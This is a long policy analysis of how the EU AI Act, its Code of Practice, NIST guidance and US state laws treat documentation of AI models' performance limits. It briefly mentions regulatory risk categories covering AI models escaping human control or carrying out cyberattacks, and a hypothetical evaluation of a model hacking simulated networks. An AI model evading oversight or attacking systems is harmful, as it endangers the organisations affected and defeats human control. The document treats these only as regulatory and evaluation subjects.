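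It can be hard to tell whether a program's design has changed when the company retrains it every year or moves it to a newer general-purpose model. Orrick describes the test as whether the developer has "substantially modified" the system, and a recital in the original Act treats a significant design change as equivalent to a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification partly as a change that the developer did not plan in its initial conformity assessment, but an exempt system may never have had that assessment. Most hiring tools will lose the exemption quickly if yearly retraining counts as a significant change. If it does not, a tool's error rate could change several times without its developer having to tell employers.

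## What the EU AI Act requires of general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose AI models must already explain their models' limitations to the companies that build on them. This duty has the same start dates as the training-data summary, August 2025 for new models and August 2027 for older ones, according to Sorena's compliance guide *GPAI and foundation model obligations*. It covers products of every kind, so the software company that sells the online shop its refund agent can ask Google about the underlying model, even though customer service is not a high-risk use. However, the detailed lists of what Google must hand over don't include how well the model performs.

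### A broad aim and a narrow list

The duty comes from Article 53(1)(b). According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the amended text, the developer's information must give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII. The developer may still protect its trade secrets.

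Companies that build AI systems and "intend to integrate" the model have a right to this information, so the software company can ask several developers for it before choosing one. The shop only uses the finished agent, so it has no such right and depends on what the software company passes on.

Most of the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII* help an engineer connect a model to other software. They include file formats, software versions, the number of parameters and the licence. The developer must also describe the model's intended tasks and the type and provenance of its data. The annex does not require developers to report accuracy, error rates or known failures.

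The item in Annex XII closest to a performance limit is the maximum size of inputs and outputs. The annex therefore covers Gemini 3.1 Pro's million-token maximum but not its score of 26.3% at that length, which Google published voluntarily. The item on data likewise covers the source of the test data but not the test results.

A developer that provides only the Annex XII items has probably not complied, because the Act separately requires that customers be able to gain a "good understanding" of the model's limitations. This is much harder to enforce than a requirement to state the maximum input size, which anyone can check, because lawyers could disagree at length about whether a customer understands a model well enough.

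Developers must also keep a technical file that the AI Office and national authorities can request. Article 53(1)(a) requires this file to include the results of the model's evaluation. *Annex XI*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, lists the file's contents in detail. Section 1, which applies to every developer, covers the training method, data, computing power and energy use, but has no item for test results. Developers must still include the results under Article 53, but they can largely decide which tests to run.

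The European Commission may set measurement methods, particularly for computing power and energy, to make the technical files comparable. Two developers might therefore have to measure their energy use the same way while each picks its own test of accuracy.

Free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they are classed as posing a systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. A company that builds on an exempt model can test it freely but cannot use Article 53(1)(b) to make the developer answer questions.

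### The Code of Practice and its form

Most of the large developers follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta has not signed, so it has to show the European Commission that it complies by other means.

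The Code includes a *Model Documentation Form* that marks who may see each entry. Downstream providers should receive their entries automatically, while the AI Office must request the entries meant for it. For simplicity, this table omits national authorities, which make their requests through the AI Office.

| Information about the model | AI Office | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum input and output size | Yes | Yes |
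| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range |
| Type and provenance of data | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes |
| Languages, regions and subjects in the data | Yes | No |
| Amount of test data | Yes | No |
| Methods for detecting bias in the training data | Yes | No |
| Test results | No field | No field |
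| Known limitations | No field | No field |

The form recommends up to 400 words on the training process but has no field for stating, for example, that accuracy falls on long documents. Some of the entries that downstream providers do not receive would at least help them work out where to look for problems. The Polish law firm from the earlier example would want to know how much of the training data was in Polish, but the entry on languages goes only to the authorities. The developer's public summary of its training data may provide some of this information.

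The entry on uses is also of limited help, because a developer may list either the uses it intends or those it prohibits. If it lists only prohibited uses, a company that makes hiring software can check whether the list mentions hiring, but not whether the developer expected the model to read CVs. The entry on extras such as evaluation code could be useful, because a customer could repeat some of the developer's tests if the developer makes that code available.

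Developers must update the form when the information in it changes. But a new version of the model could miss twice as many termination clauses as the old one, and only a name and some dates might change in the downstream provider's copy of the form.

### Limitations on request

When a downstream provider asks, Measure 1.2 of the Code's *Transparency Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to supply any further information the provider needs for a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations relevant to its product. Signatories must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional, and they may withhold trade secrets.

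There is a good case for this arrangement, because Google cannot know whether a customer cares about refunds, contracts or CVs. A specific answer may be more useful than a 200-page system card, and a fixed list of test results would include many that each customer doesn't need.

But customers have to know what to ask. The company that makes the contract summariser would probably ask how accuracy changes as contracts get longer, but it might not think to ask how well the model follows a price through several amendments. The answers are also private, so companies with the same question each have to ask it separately and can't check whether the others got the same answer. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing their documentation but does not require it.

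Measure 1.2 does not expressly require new tests either. If Google had never tested a model on Polish contracts, it could presumably say so without then running the test.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The European Commission can also designate other models, as Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* explains. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that these rules would cover about 5–15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

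Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Section 2 of Annex XI also requires their technical files to contain evaluation results, including the criteria, the metrics and "the methodology on the identification of limitations". This wording is broad enough to cover an ordinary weakness, such as overlooking termination clauses in contracts.

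The Code treats Section 2 more narrowly. Measure 10.1 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only evaluations carried out under that chapter, which defines a model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk. A developer that follows the Code can therefore leave its tests of everyday reliability out of this part of the file.

The most detailed document under the Code is the Model Report, which a developer normally has to give the AI Office by the time it releases a model. In the report, the developer must explain how it ran each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each one. Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to justify in detail why it considers the systemic risks acceptable, and to state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold".

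This is the closest the EU rules for general-purpose models come to a duty to document operational limits. Suppose a developer gives its model two hours to break into each of 20 simulated company networks, and the model fails every time. The developer concludes that the risk from hacking is acceptable. Its Model Report might state that this conclusion would no longer hold if the model could work for a week at a time or had access to new hacking tools.

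If one of those conditions arose, the developer would have to update the report. If the developer itself planned to give the model the new tools, it would have to repeat the risk assessment and finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The arrangement resembles the expiry date proposed in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*.

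### Why a risk report is no guide to reliability

The safety chapter requires every developer it covers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but an error such as a wrong refund would not count as one.

The tests also measure something different from what the online shop needs to know, which is how often the normal version makes mistakes on ordinary requests. A developer testing for hacking ability tries to find the most that a model can do, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. The chapter therefore requires developers to give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. A success rate of one in 20 may alarm the AI Office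 if the task is breaking into networks, but an agent that handled refunds correctly at that rate would be useless to the shop.

The chapter does list "lack of performance reliability" and a tendency to hallucinate among the possible sources of systemic risk. A developer might therefore have to examine unreliable answers if they could contribute to, for instance, a power grid failure. It would have no reason under the chapter to count the clauses missing from contract summaries.

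The Code gives the software company no right to read the Model Report. Developers must publish a summary only if and to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

The chapter's standards for testing would still be worth copying. Its examples of good practice include using large enough samples, repeating evaluations under different conditions, and documenting how the test differs from real use. These would improve the measurement of error rates in contract summaries as much as a test of hacking ability.

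### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to Christoph, the office can demand documents, then test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order changes and, in the most serious cases, take the model off the market.

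The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A developer that intentionally or negligently gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces the same cap, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

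The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission calls a "first tool of choice". The Commission intends to use the formal powers where those discussions are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

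In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the European Commission's questions to some developers of the most advanced models. The developers had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv mentions no questions about error rates or about the information that downstream providers receive.

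Those priorities are understandable, since the requests followed several incidents in which AI models had broken into real companies' systems. The AI Office is also short of staff, so it will probably deal with stolen models before it deals with vague answers about contract summaries. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

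Downstream providers can report such answers themselves. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how to report a developer that has broken the rules. The downstream provider fills in a form, gives its reasons and emails the form, preferably with evidence.

A company that builds on a model cannot complain anonymously. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the developer can see the file when it defends itself, and the European Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the case. A small company may hesitate to accuse a supplier whose model its whole product depends on. It would also need a clear breach to report. Refusing to state the maximum input size would be a clear breach, but replying "we have not tested that"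 might not be.

### What a hiring company could find out

Article 13 requires the company with the interview-recommendation program to write instructions for employers by 2 December 2027. If the company built the program on a general-purpose model whose developer has signed the Code, the developer's documentation would help much more with some parts of the instructions than with others.

| Part of the instructions | What the model's developer supplies | What the hiring company still needs |
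|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Intended or prohibited uses, and the acceptable use policy | A decision on which jobs the program is for |
| Accuracy | No figure in the form | The rate at which the program misses qualified applicants |
| Circumstances that may affect accuracy | Maximum input size; relevant limitations on request | Results for scanned CVs and career breaks |
| Risks, including from misuse | Acceptable use policy; relevant limitations on request | Evidence of how recruiters use the recommendations |
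| Particular groups | Type and provenance of data | Results for people with foreign qualifications |
| Input data | Accepted formats and maximum sizes | The kinds of CV the program reads well |
| Planned changes | Updated documentation for new versions | Test results with the new version |
| Lifetime and maintenance | Release date, but no end date | A promise of how long the model will be available |

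The company can measure the most important figure, its miss rate, without the developer's help. It did so by running the finished program on past applications, and it could do the same with any model.

A figure from the developer could not replace that test. Suppose the developer says the model reads each fact on a CV correctly 99% of the time, and the program relies on three facts: the degree, the last job and the years of experience. If errors are independent, the program gets all three right for 0.99³, or about 97%, of applicants. Not all of the other 3% would be wrongly rejected, because an error in the length of a job may change nothing, though a misread degree could keep someone from getting an interview. The miss rate also depends on how the program weighs the facts, which the model's developer doesn't know.

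The company will find it much harder to discover conditions it has not thought to test. Other customers may already have told the developer that the model confuses the columns in a popular CV layout. The form has no place for that information, so it would help the company to ask an open question, such as whether the developer knows of any problems with reading CVs. Measure 1.2 would probably require the developer to mention the layout, since it is directly relevant to the product. If the company asked only about scanned documents, it might never learn about the problem.

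The company gets little help in learning how the program performs for particular groups, even if it asks good questions. The developer reports its methods for detecting bias to the authorities, not to the company, and those methods cover the training data rather than the program's decisions. To check how the program treats qualified applicants with foreign qualifications, the company would have to find more of them than the 60 it has tested so far.

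The entries about the future are the riskiest to write. The company's instructions give a lifetime of three years and an expected miss rate after each retraining. If the developer withdraws the model after 18 months, the company has to switch to another model and repeat all the measurements. The Code requires developers to update their documentation but doesn't expressly require them to warn customers before a change.

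The company could try to negotiate such a warning into the written agreement it must have with the developer anyway. A large bank might get a year's notice and a list of known failures, but a small software company probably could not.

The European Commission could reduce that dependence on bargaining power without waiting for another reform of the whole Act. Article 53(6) lets it amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments", and models that accept far longer texts than they can handle well would be a plausible reason for an amendment. An amended Annex XII could require test results at several input lengths and a list of the languages the developer has tested. The hiring company would still have to measure its own error rates, but it could start with the conditions in which the model is known to do badly.

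## What the NIST frameworks ask for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, publishes the best-known American guidance on AI risk. The guidance is voluntary, but it covers some of what the EU AI Act leaves out, including how a system behaves beyond its limits. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In July 2024, it added a Generative AI Profile for systems that produce text, images and similar content.

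### The parts that concern limits

The framework divides the work into four functions. "Govern" settles who in a company is responsible for AI risk, "map" identifies what a system is for and what could go wrong, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the company does about the results. Each function contains short statements, called subcategories, of what the company should have in place. Of those in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), five deal most directly with limits:

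- **MAP 2.2:** The company documents the system's "knowledge limits" and how people can use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help them make decisions.
- **MEASURE 2.4:** The company monitors how the system and its components behave in use.
- **MEASURE 2.5:** The company demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents the limits on how far this holds outside the conditions in which it developed the technology.
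- **MEASURE 2.6:** The company regularly checks for safety risks and demonstrates that the system can fail safely, particularly beyond its knowledge limits.
- **MANAGE 4.1:** The company carries out a monitoring plan after release, which includes user feedback, appeals, incidents and the system's eventual retirement.

None of these requires a number, so the company that sells the contract summariser could write "accuracy may not carry over to very long contracts" and reasonably claim to have met MEASURE 2.5.

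MEASURE 1.1 is less obviously about limits but may be just as useful. It calls for companies to record the risks they have identified but will not, or cannot, measure. A company that had thought about how its summariser handles Polish contracts, but never tested it on any, would have to write that down. The subcategory does not help with risks that nobody thought of.

### What the Playbook suggests

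Most of the practical detail is in the Playbook, an online companion to the framework. For MEASURE 2.5, NIST's *Measure* suggests a nearly complete method for documenting operational limits.

The summariser company would first define the conditions under which it will validate the program, such as English contracts of up to 70,000 tokens. It would then test the program outside normal use, for example on contracts of 100,000 tokens, and report how much the results vary. It would also decide what happens when a customer exceeds the limit. If someone uploads a contract of 90,000 tokens, the program could warn them that the contract is outside its validated range and recommend that a lawyer review the summary. The company would log the input and the program's settings. If many customers upload such contracts, the company could improve the program and extend the range.

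This works well for length, but it would not catch an unfamiliar type of clause unless the company had a way to detect one. Logging the input could also be a problem for law firms, whose contracts are often confidential.

For MEASURE 2.4, NIST suggests comparing performance in use with pre-release results, and setting up alerts for when new inputs or outputs differ from those in the earlier tests. If a new law changed the wording of leases, such an alert might prompt the summariser company to have lawyers check some summaries. The company would still have to decide how large a decline it could accept, a question the Playbook raises under a neighbouring subcategory but does not answer.

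The advice on MEASURE 2.6 includes stress tests beyond known limitations and a record of the conditions under which the system has been shown to fail safely. The range in which a system fails safely can be much wider than the range in which it works reliably. The weld camera might inspect parts reliably only at angles up to 30 degrees, but set parts aside for a human inspector at any angle up to 90. A factory would want to know both figures. If nobody had tested the camera with a greasy lens, that condition would fall outside both ranges.

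For MAP 2.2, the Playbook suggests documenting the settings and conditions outside the intended use. For MANAGE 4.1, it suggests testing again after release and retiring systems that exceed the company's risk tolerance. It is less clear who should do this work when one company builds the model and another runs the product. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which describes a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists monitoring and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as subjects for future work.

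NIST also says organisations can borrow as many or as few suggestions from the Playbook as they want, and describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps". A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's statement that it follows the NIST framework. The buyer would have to ask which suggestions the supplier followed, and see the results.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

The Generative AI Profile applies the same subcategories to systems such as chatbots. It lists 12 risks, including "confabulation", its term for false content that a system presents confidently. For MEASURE 2.5, it advises companies not to extrapolate a system's abilities from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal tests. Its example is exams designed for people, since a system that passes a professional licensing exam may still be unreliable in that profession.

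This is sound advice for general-purpose models because their abilities are uneven. A model that scores well on a bar exam may still fail to notice that a contract lacks a termination clause. But the Profile does not specify which tests would be broad enough, or require a developer to publish results for different input lengths or languages.

### Newer guidance on testing

NIST has since turned to how developers should run and report tests. Much of this work comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the US government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, so recent documents use different names. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published in November 2026, calls the centre CAISSI.

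In early 2026, the centre asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making such tests valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings from research on how reliable AI agents are, which a single benchmark score can hide.

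A companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they are meant to represent. Suppose the summariser company tests 100 contracts ten times each, and the program gets the same four wrong every time. Its error rate on those contracts is 4%, and further repeats would not change that. For similar contracts in general, four errors in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 10%. An analyst who treated the 1,000 runs as 1,000 separate contracts would report a range of about 3–5%, which would make the program look much more likely to meet a 5% ceiling than the evidence supports.

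Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model that separates the sources of variation in the results and estimates how difficult each question is. A developer could use those estimates to look for limits. For example, if the most difficult questions all involved long contracts, the developer would know to test more closely how length affects performance.

Two other NIST projects deal with the choice of test. In August, NIST published a draft framework, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to design their own evaluations. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026) describes it as a four-stage method that applies to everything from simple statistical models to agents. The framework could suit the online shop, whose refund requests differ from those in any public benchmark. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported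 on the other project, which grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST supplies. Developers cannot train on test questions they have never seen, so the scores should be harder to inflate.

### A draft template for model documentation

NIST's documentation work is closer to a disclosure form. In July 2026, it published *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which it calls a "zero draft", meaning a preliminary text for standards bodies to develop. NIST plans to submit the final version to the American committee that takes part in international AI standards work. If that committee and its international counterpart accept the proposal, NIST will be one of many participants in writing the eventual standard.

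The draft has a basic template and a more detailed default profile. In the profile, a field can be required, recommended or optional, and some fields become recommended only under certain conditions. These are the fields for models that matter most for limits:

| Field | Status in the default profile |
|---|---|
| Known limitations | Recommended if the developer knows of a likely use for which the model is technically ill suited |
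| Limits revealed by testing | Recommended if they would not necessarily be obvious to users |
| Test metrics and results | Recommended |
| Performance under distribution shift and attack | Optional |
| Uncertainty in the test results | Optional |
| Monitoring, including how the developer detects drift | Recommended |

A developer can leave out recommended fields and still claim to conform to the draft's default profile. For a model sold under licence, it would need to provide little more than a way to identify the model, a short description, the licence terms and a version number for the document, so it could conform without reporting any test results. The draft uses "shall" only to define conformance, and NIST states that it has no regulatory intent.

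The draft also covers models and datasets but not finished systems, and it excludes even the filters that many developers supply with a model. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature, and they found no principled way to include some components and leave out others. This scope is a reasonable place to start, but buyers such as the online shop use the finished system.

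The template's main strength is that other organisations can make it stricter. Anyone may write a profile for a particular area of use, and a profile can make an optional field required or add new fields. An employers' association could write one for models used in hiring that requires error rates on scanned CVs. A certification scheme can also require fields that the standard only recommends. Developers would then report the same kinds of information in the same places, making their models easier to compare.

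### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

The simplest way to make MEASURE 2.5 binding is to put it in a contract. Suppose a city government buys the contract summariser and copies MEASURE 2.5 into the purchase agreement. If the company fails to document the program's limits, it has broken the agreement, and the city can use whatever remedies the agreement provides. Because MEASURE 2.5 is vague, the city would do better to demand error rates at 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 tokens, along with the number of contracts in each test.

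The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, encourages companies to follow NIST's guidance without requiring it. The act prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework.

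The Texas law gives companies only a weak reason to document limits. It also protects a company that discovers the violation through testing or feedback from others, even if the company doesn't follow NIST. And it does not prohibit selling a contract summariser that misses termination clauses.

Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a company accused of a violation could have defended itself by showing that it had found and corrected the violation and otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect.

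A law that refers to NIST's latest text changes whenever NIST revises that text. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress, and a revision of the Playbook will follow. The five subcategories on limits could stay the same, because none of them mentions those subjects. But if NIST also revised the Generative AI Profile, companies in Texas would have to meet the new version to use that part of the defence, even though the Texas legislature had not voted on the change.

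### NIST and the EU side by side

The EU rules for high-risk systems are stricter about who must receive information and what happens if a company withholds it, but NIST's guidance covers unfamiliar conditions and failure more fully.

| Subject | NIST framework and Playbook | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits | MAP 2.2: knowledge limits, in enough detail to support decisions; no figures required | Article 13: expected accuracy and its metrics, plus known circumstances that may affect it; no express duty to give figures for those circumstances |
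| Unfamiliar conditions | MEASURE 2.5: limits on how far results generalise; the Playbook suggests tests outside normal use | Annex IV: capabilities, limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes; no set range of test conditions |
| Failure beyond the limits | MEASURE 2.6: evidence that the system can fail safely; the Playbook suggests recording the range tested | Article 15: resilience to faults and errors; fail-safe plans are one option |
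| Performance after release | MEASURE 2.4 and MANAGE 4.1: monitoring; the Playbook suggests alerts for drift | Article 72: a monitoring plan and relevant data throughout the system's lifetime |
| What the company did not measure | MEASURE 1.1: a record of identified risks left unmeasured; the Playbook suggests giving reasons | No general requirement |
| Who receives the information | Mostly left to the company | Deployers receive instructions; authorities can request the technical file |
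| Consequence of leaving it out | None, unless a contract or another law refers to NIST | Once the rules apply, authorities can order corrections, withdraw the product or impose fines |

A company could use the NIST Playbook alongside the EU rules. If the hiring-software company followed the Playbook, it would probably test scanned CVs separately, and the EU rules would then require it to keep the results in its technical file. Following NIST's guidance would not give the company a presumption of compliance in the EU.

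A competitor that tested less would still have fewer problems to disclose under Article 13. Making MEASURE 1.1 binding would reduce that advantage, because the competitor would have to list the risks it had identified but not measured.

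## What United States laws and bills require or propose

None of the main American laws and bills on AI documentation would require a developer to state a performance boundary or publish a degradation curve, which shows measured performance at several values of a condition. Most would require developers to disclose something about their products. How much they must disclose depends on what triggers the requirement, which may be selling a tool for important decisions about people, training a very large model, or seeking protection from lawsuits.

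| Law or bill | Trigger | Status | Closest it comes to performance limits | Boundary or curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Selling a tool that influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Due to apply from 1 January 2027; a lawsuit may delay enforcement | Known limitations, and circumstances in which deployers should not use the tool | Neither |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 | Supported languages, intended uses and restrictions | Neither |
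| New York's RAISE Act | The same amount of training | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Disclosures modelled on California's | Neither |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same amount of training | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 | The same list as California's | Neither |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Seeking immunity from certain lawsuits | In committee as of June 2026 | Performance metrics, limitations and failure modes | Neither |
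| Great American AI Act (US House) | Developing frontier models, with revenue above $500 million | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Safety reports on new models | Neither |

### Colorado's duty to inform deployers

Colorado originally came closest to the EU's approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers of systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan to tell deployers about the systems' "known or reasonably foreseeable limitations" and to describe how they evaluated the systems' performance before selling them.

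The legislature replaced the act before these duties applied. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). From 1 January 2027, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to give each deployer:

- the tool's intended uses, and any uses known to be harmful or inappropriate
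- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations, including circumstances in which nobody should use it
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- other information the deployer needs for its own notices to the public

The new law drops the words "reasonably foreseeable" and the requirement to describe how the developer evaluated performance. Suppose the company that sells the interview-recommendation program has never checked how it treats career changers. Under the 2024 wording, an employer could have argued that the company should have foreseen the problem and warned about it. Under the new law, the company has nothing to disclose because it doesn't know of a problem. It does know of a problem with scanned CVs, but stating that "accuracy may be lower" would probably be enough, since the law does not require a figure.

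The new law has stronger rules on changes over time. A developer must notify deployers of any update that it "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to materially affect the tool's performance in its intended use. If yearly retraining raised the share of qualified applicants the program misses from 6% to 10%, the company would probably have to notify employers even if it had not measured the increase, but it would not have to give them the new rate. A developer must also report changes to the tool's limitations, which arguably include a weakness it discovers after the sale. The EU's monitoring rules have no such requirement.

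The law does little to help a company that builds on a general-purpose model. A supplier of a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to be used in deciding whether someone gets a job, a home or another service the law covers, or did something similar. If Google offers its model for general use, it probably owes the hiring company nothing. The 2024 act would have required developers to share documentation with other developers of the same system, but its replacement mentions only deployers. The law doesn't cover the refund agent or the contract summariser, because neither helps make these decisions.

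Colorado also gives developers a reason to write down exclusions. If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, the developer is liable only to the extent that the employer used the program in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised or otherwise provided for. The developer of a hiring program could therefore exclude scanned CVs in its instructions and argue that an employer who used them anyway was at fault. It might also exclude long CVs and foreign qualifications without measuring whether the program does badly on either. Employers would then know which uses were excluded, but not how much accuracy they would lose. A program that excluded half the applicants would presumably be harder to sell, however, so the developer also has a reason to limit exclusions.

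Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company normally has 60 days to fix a fixable violation before the attorney general can take it to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 extra full-time employees. That is enough to answer some complaints but hardly enough to check whether developers' lists of limitations are complete.

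Both versions have drawn criticism. EPIC, a privacy group, describes the 2024 act as the first of its kind in the country in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and notes that the new law repeals significant portions of it. Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed the original. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, xAI sued to overturn the 2024 act as unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the case. A December 2025 executive order seeking to limit state AI laws had already singled out Colorado's.

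One advantage of the narrower wording is that a developer can comply by writing down what it knows. Under a "reasonably foreseeable" standard, a court may decide with hindsight what the developer should have expected. That is a fair worry about rare failures, but less so about scanned CVs, which any company selling hiring software should expect.

It is uncertain when enforcement of the new law can begin. In June 2026, LawFuel reported that a court order suspending enforcement of the old law also covers its replacement. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules to request an injunction, and the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The attorney general's deadline for the main rules is 1 January 2027, so the law could take effect weeks or months before the state can enforce it.

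### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states regulate the developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Their laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The laws cover these models in any product, so legislators do not have to list every use in advance.

Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the state's law, a developer must publish a transparency report with every new or substantially modified frontier model. The report has to state:

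- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they do if it does.

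The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. If the contract summariser missed a clause and cost a customer $10 million, the loss would be too small to count. A $2 billion loss from the same mistake would not count either, because it would not involve any of those three things.

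SB 53 covers capabilities and evaluations only where they concern disasters. The thresholds in a developer's framework mark the point at which a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. They don't identify its performance boundary, the point at which it becomes too unreliable to use. A new model could cross a danger threshold and still lose track of a price that changes several times in a contract.

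The items on ordinary use do not require test results. A developer can list Polish as a supported language without testing the model on any Polish contracts, and Google could delete the long-text scores from its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro without breaching SB 53. The law's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its own framework, so a customer misled about accuracy would have to rely on other law, such as consumer protection. AB 2013, California's separate rule on training data, does not require test results either.

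The legislature justified SB 53 on the grounds that large developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed such laws because it worries that regulation will slow AI development. The paper nevertheless points to signs of agreement on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, and mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

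New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a longer dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes opposing pressure from the technology industry and from sponsors who wanted stronger guardrails. Hochul signed the agreed amendments in March 2026.

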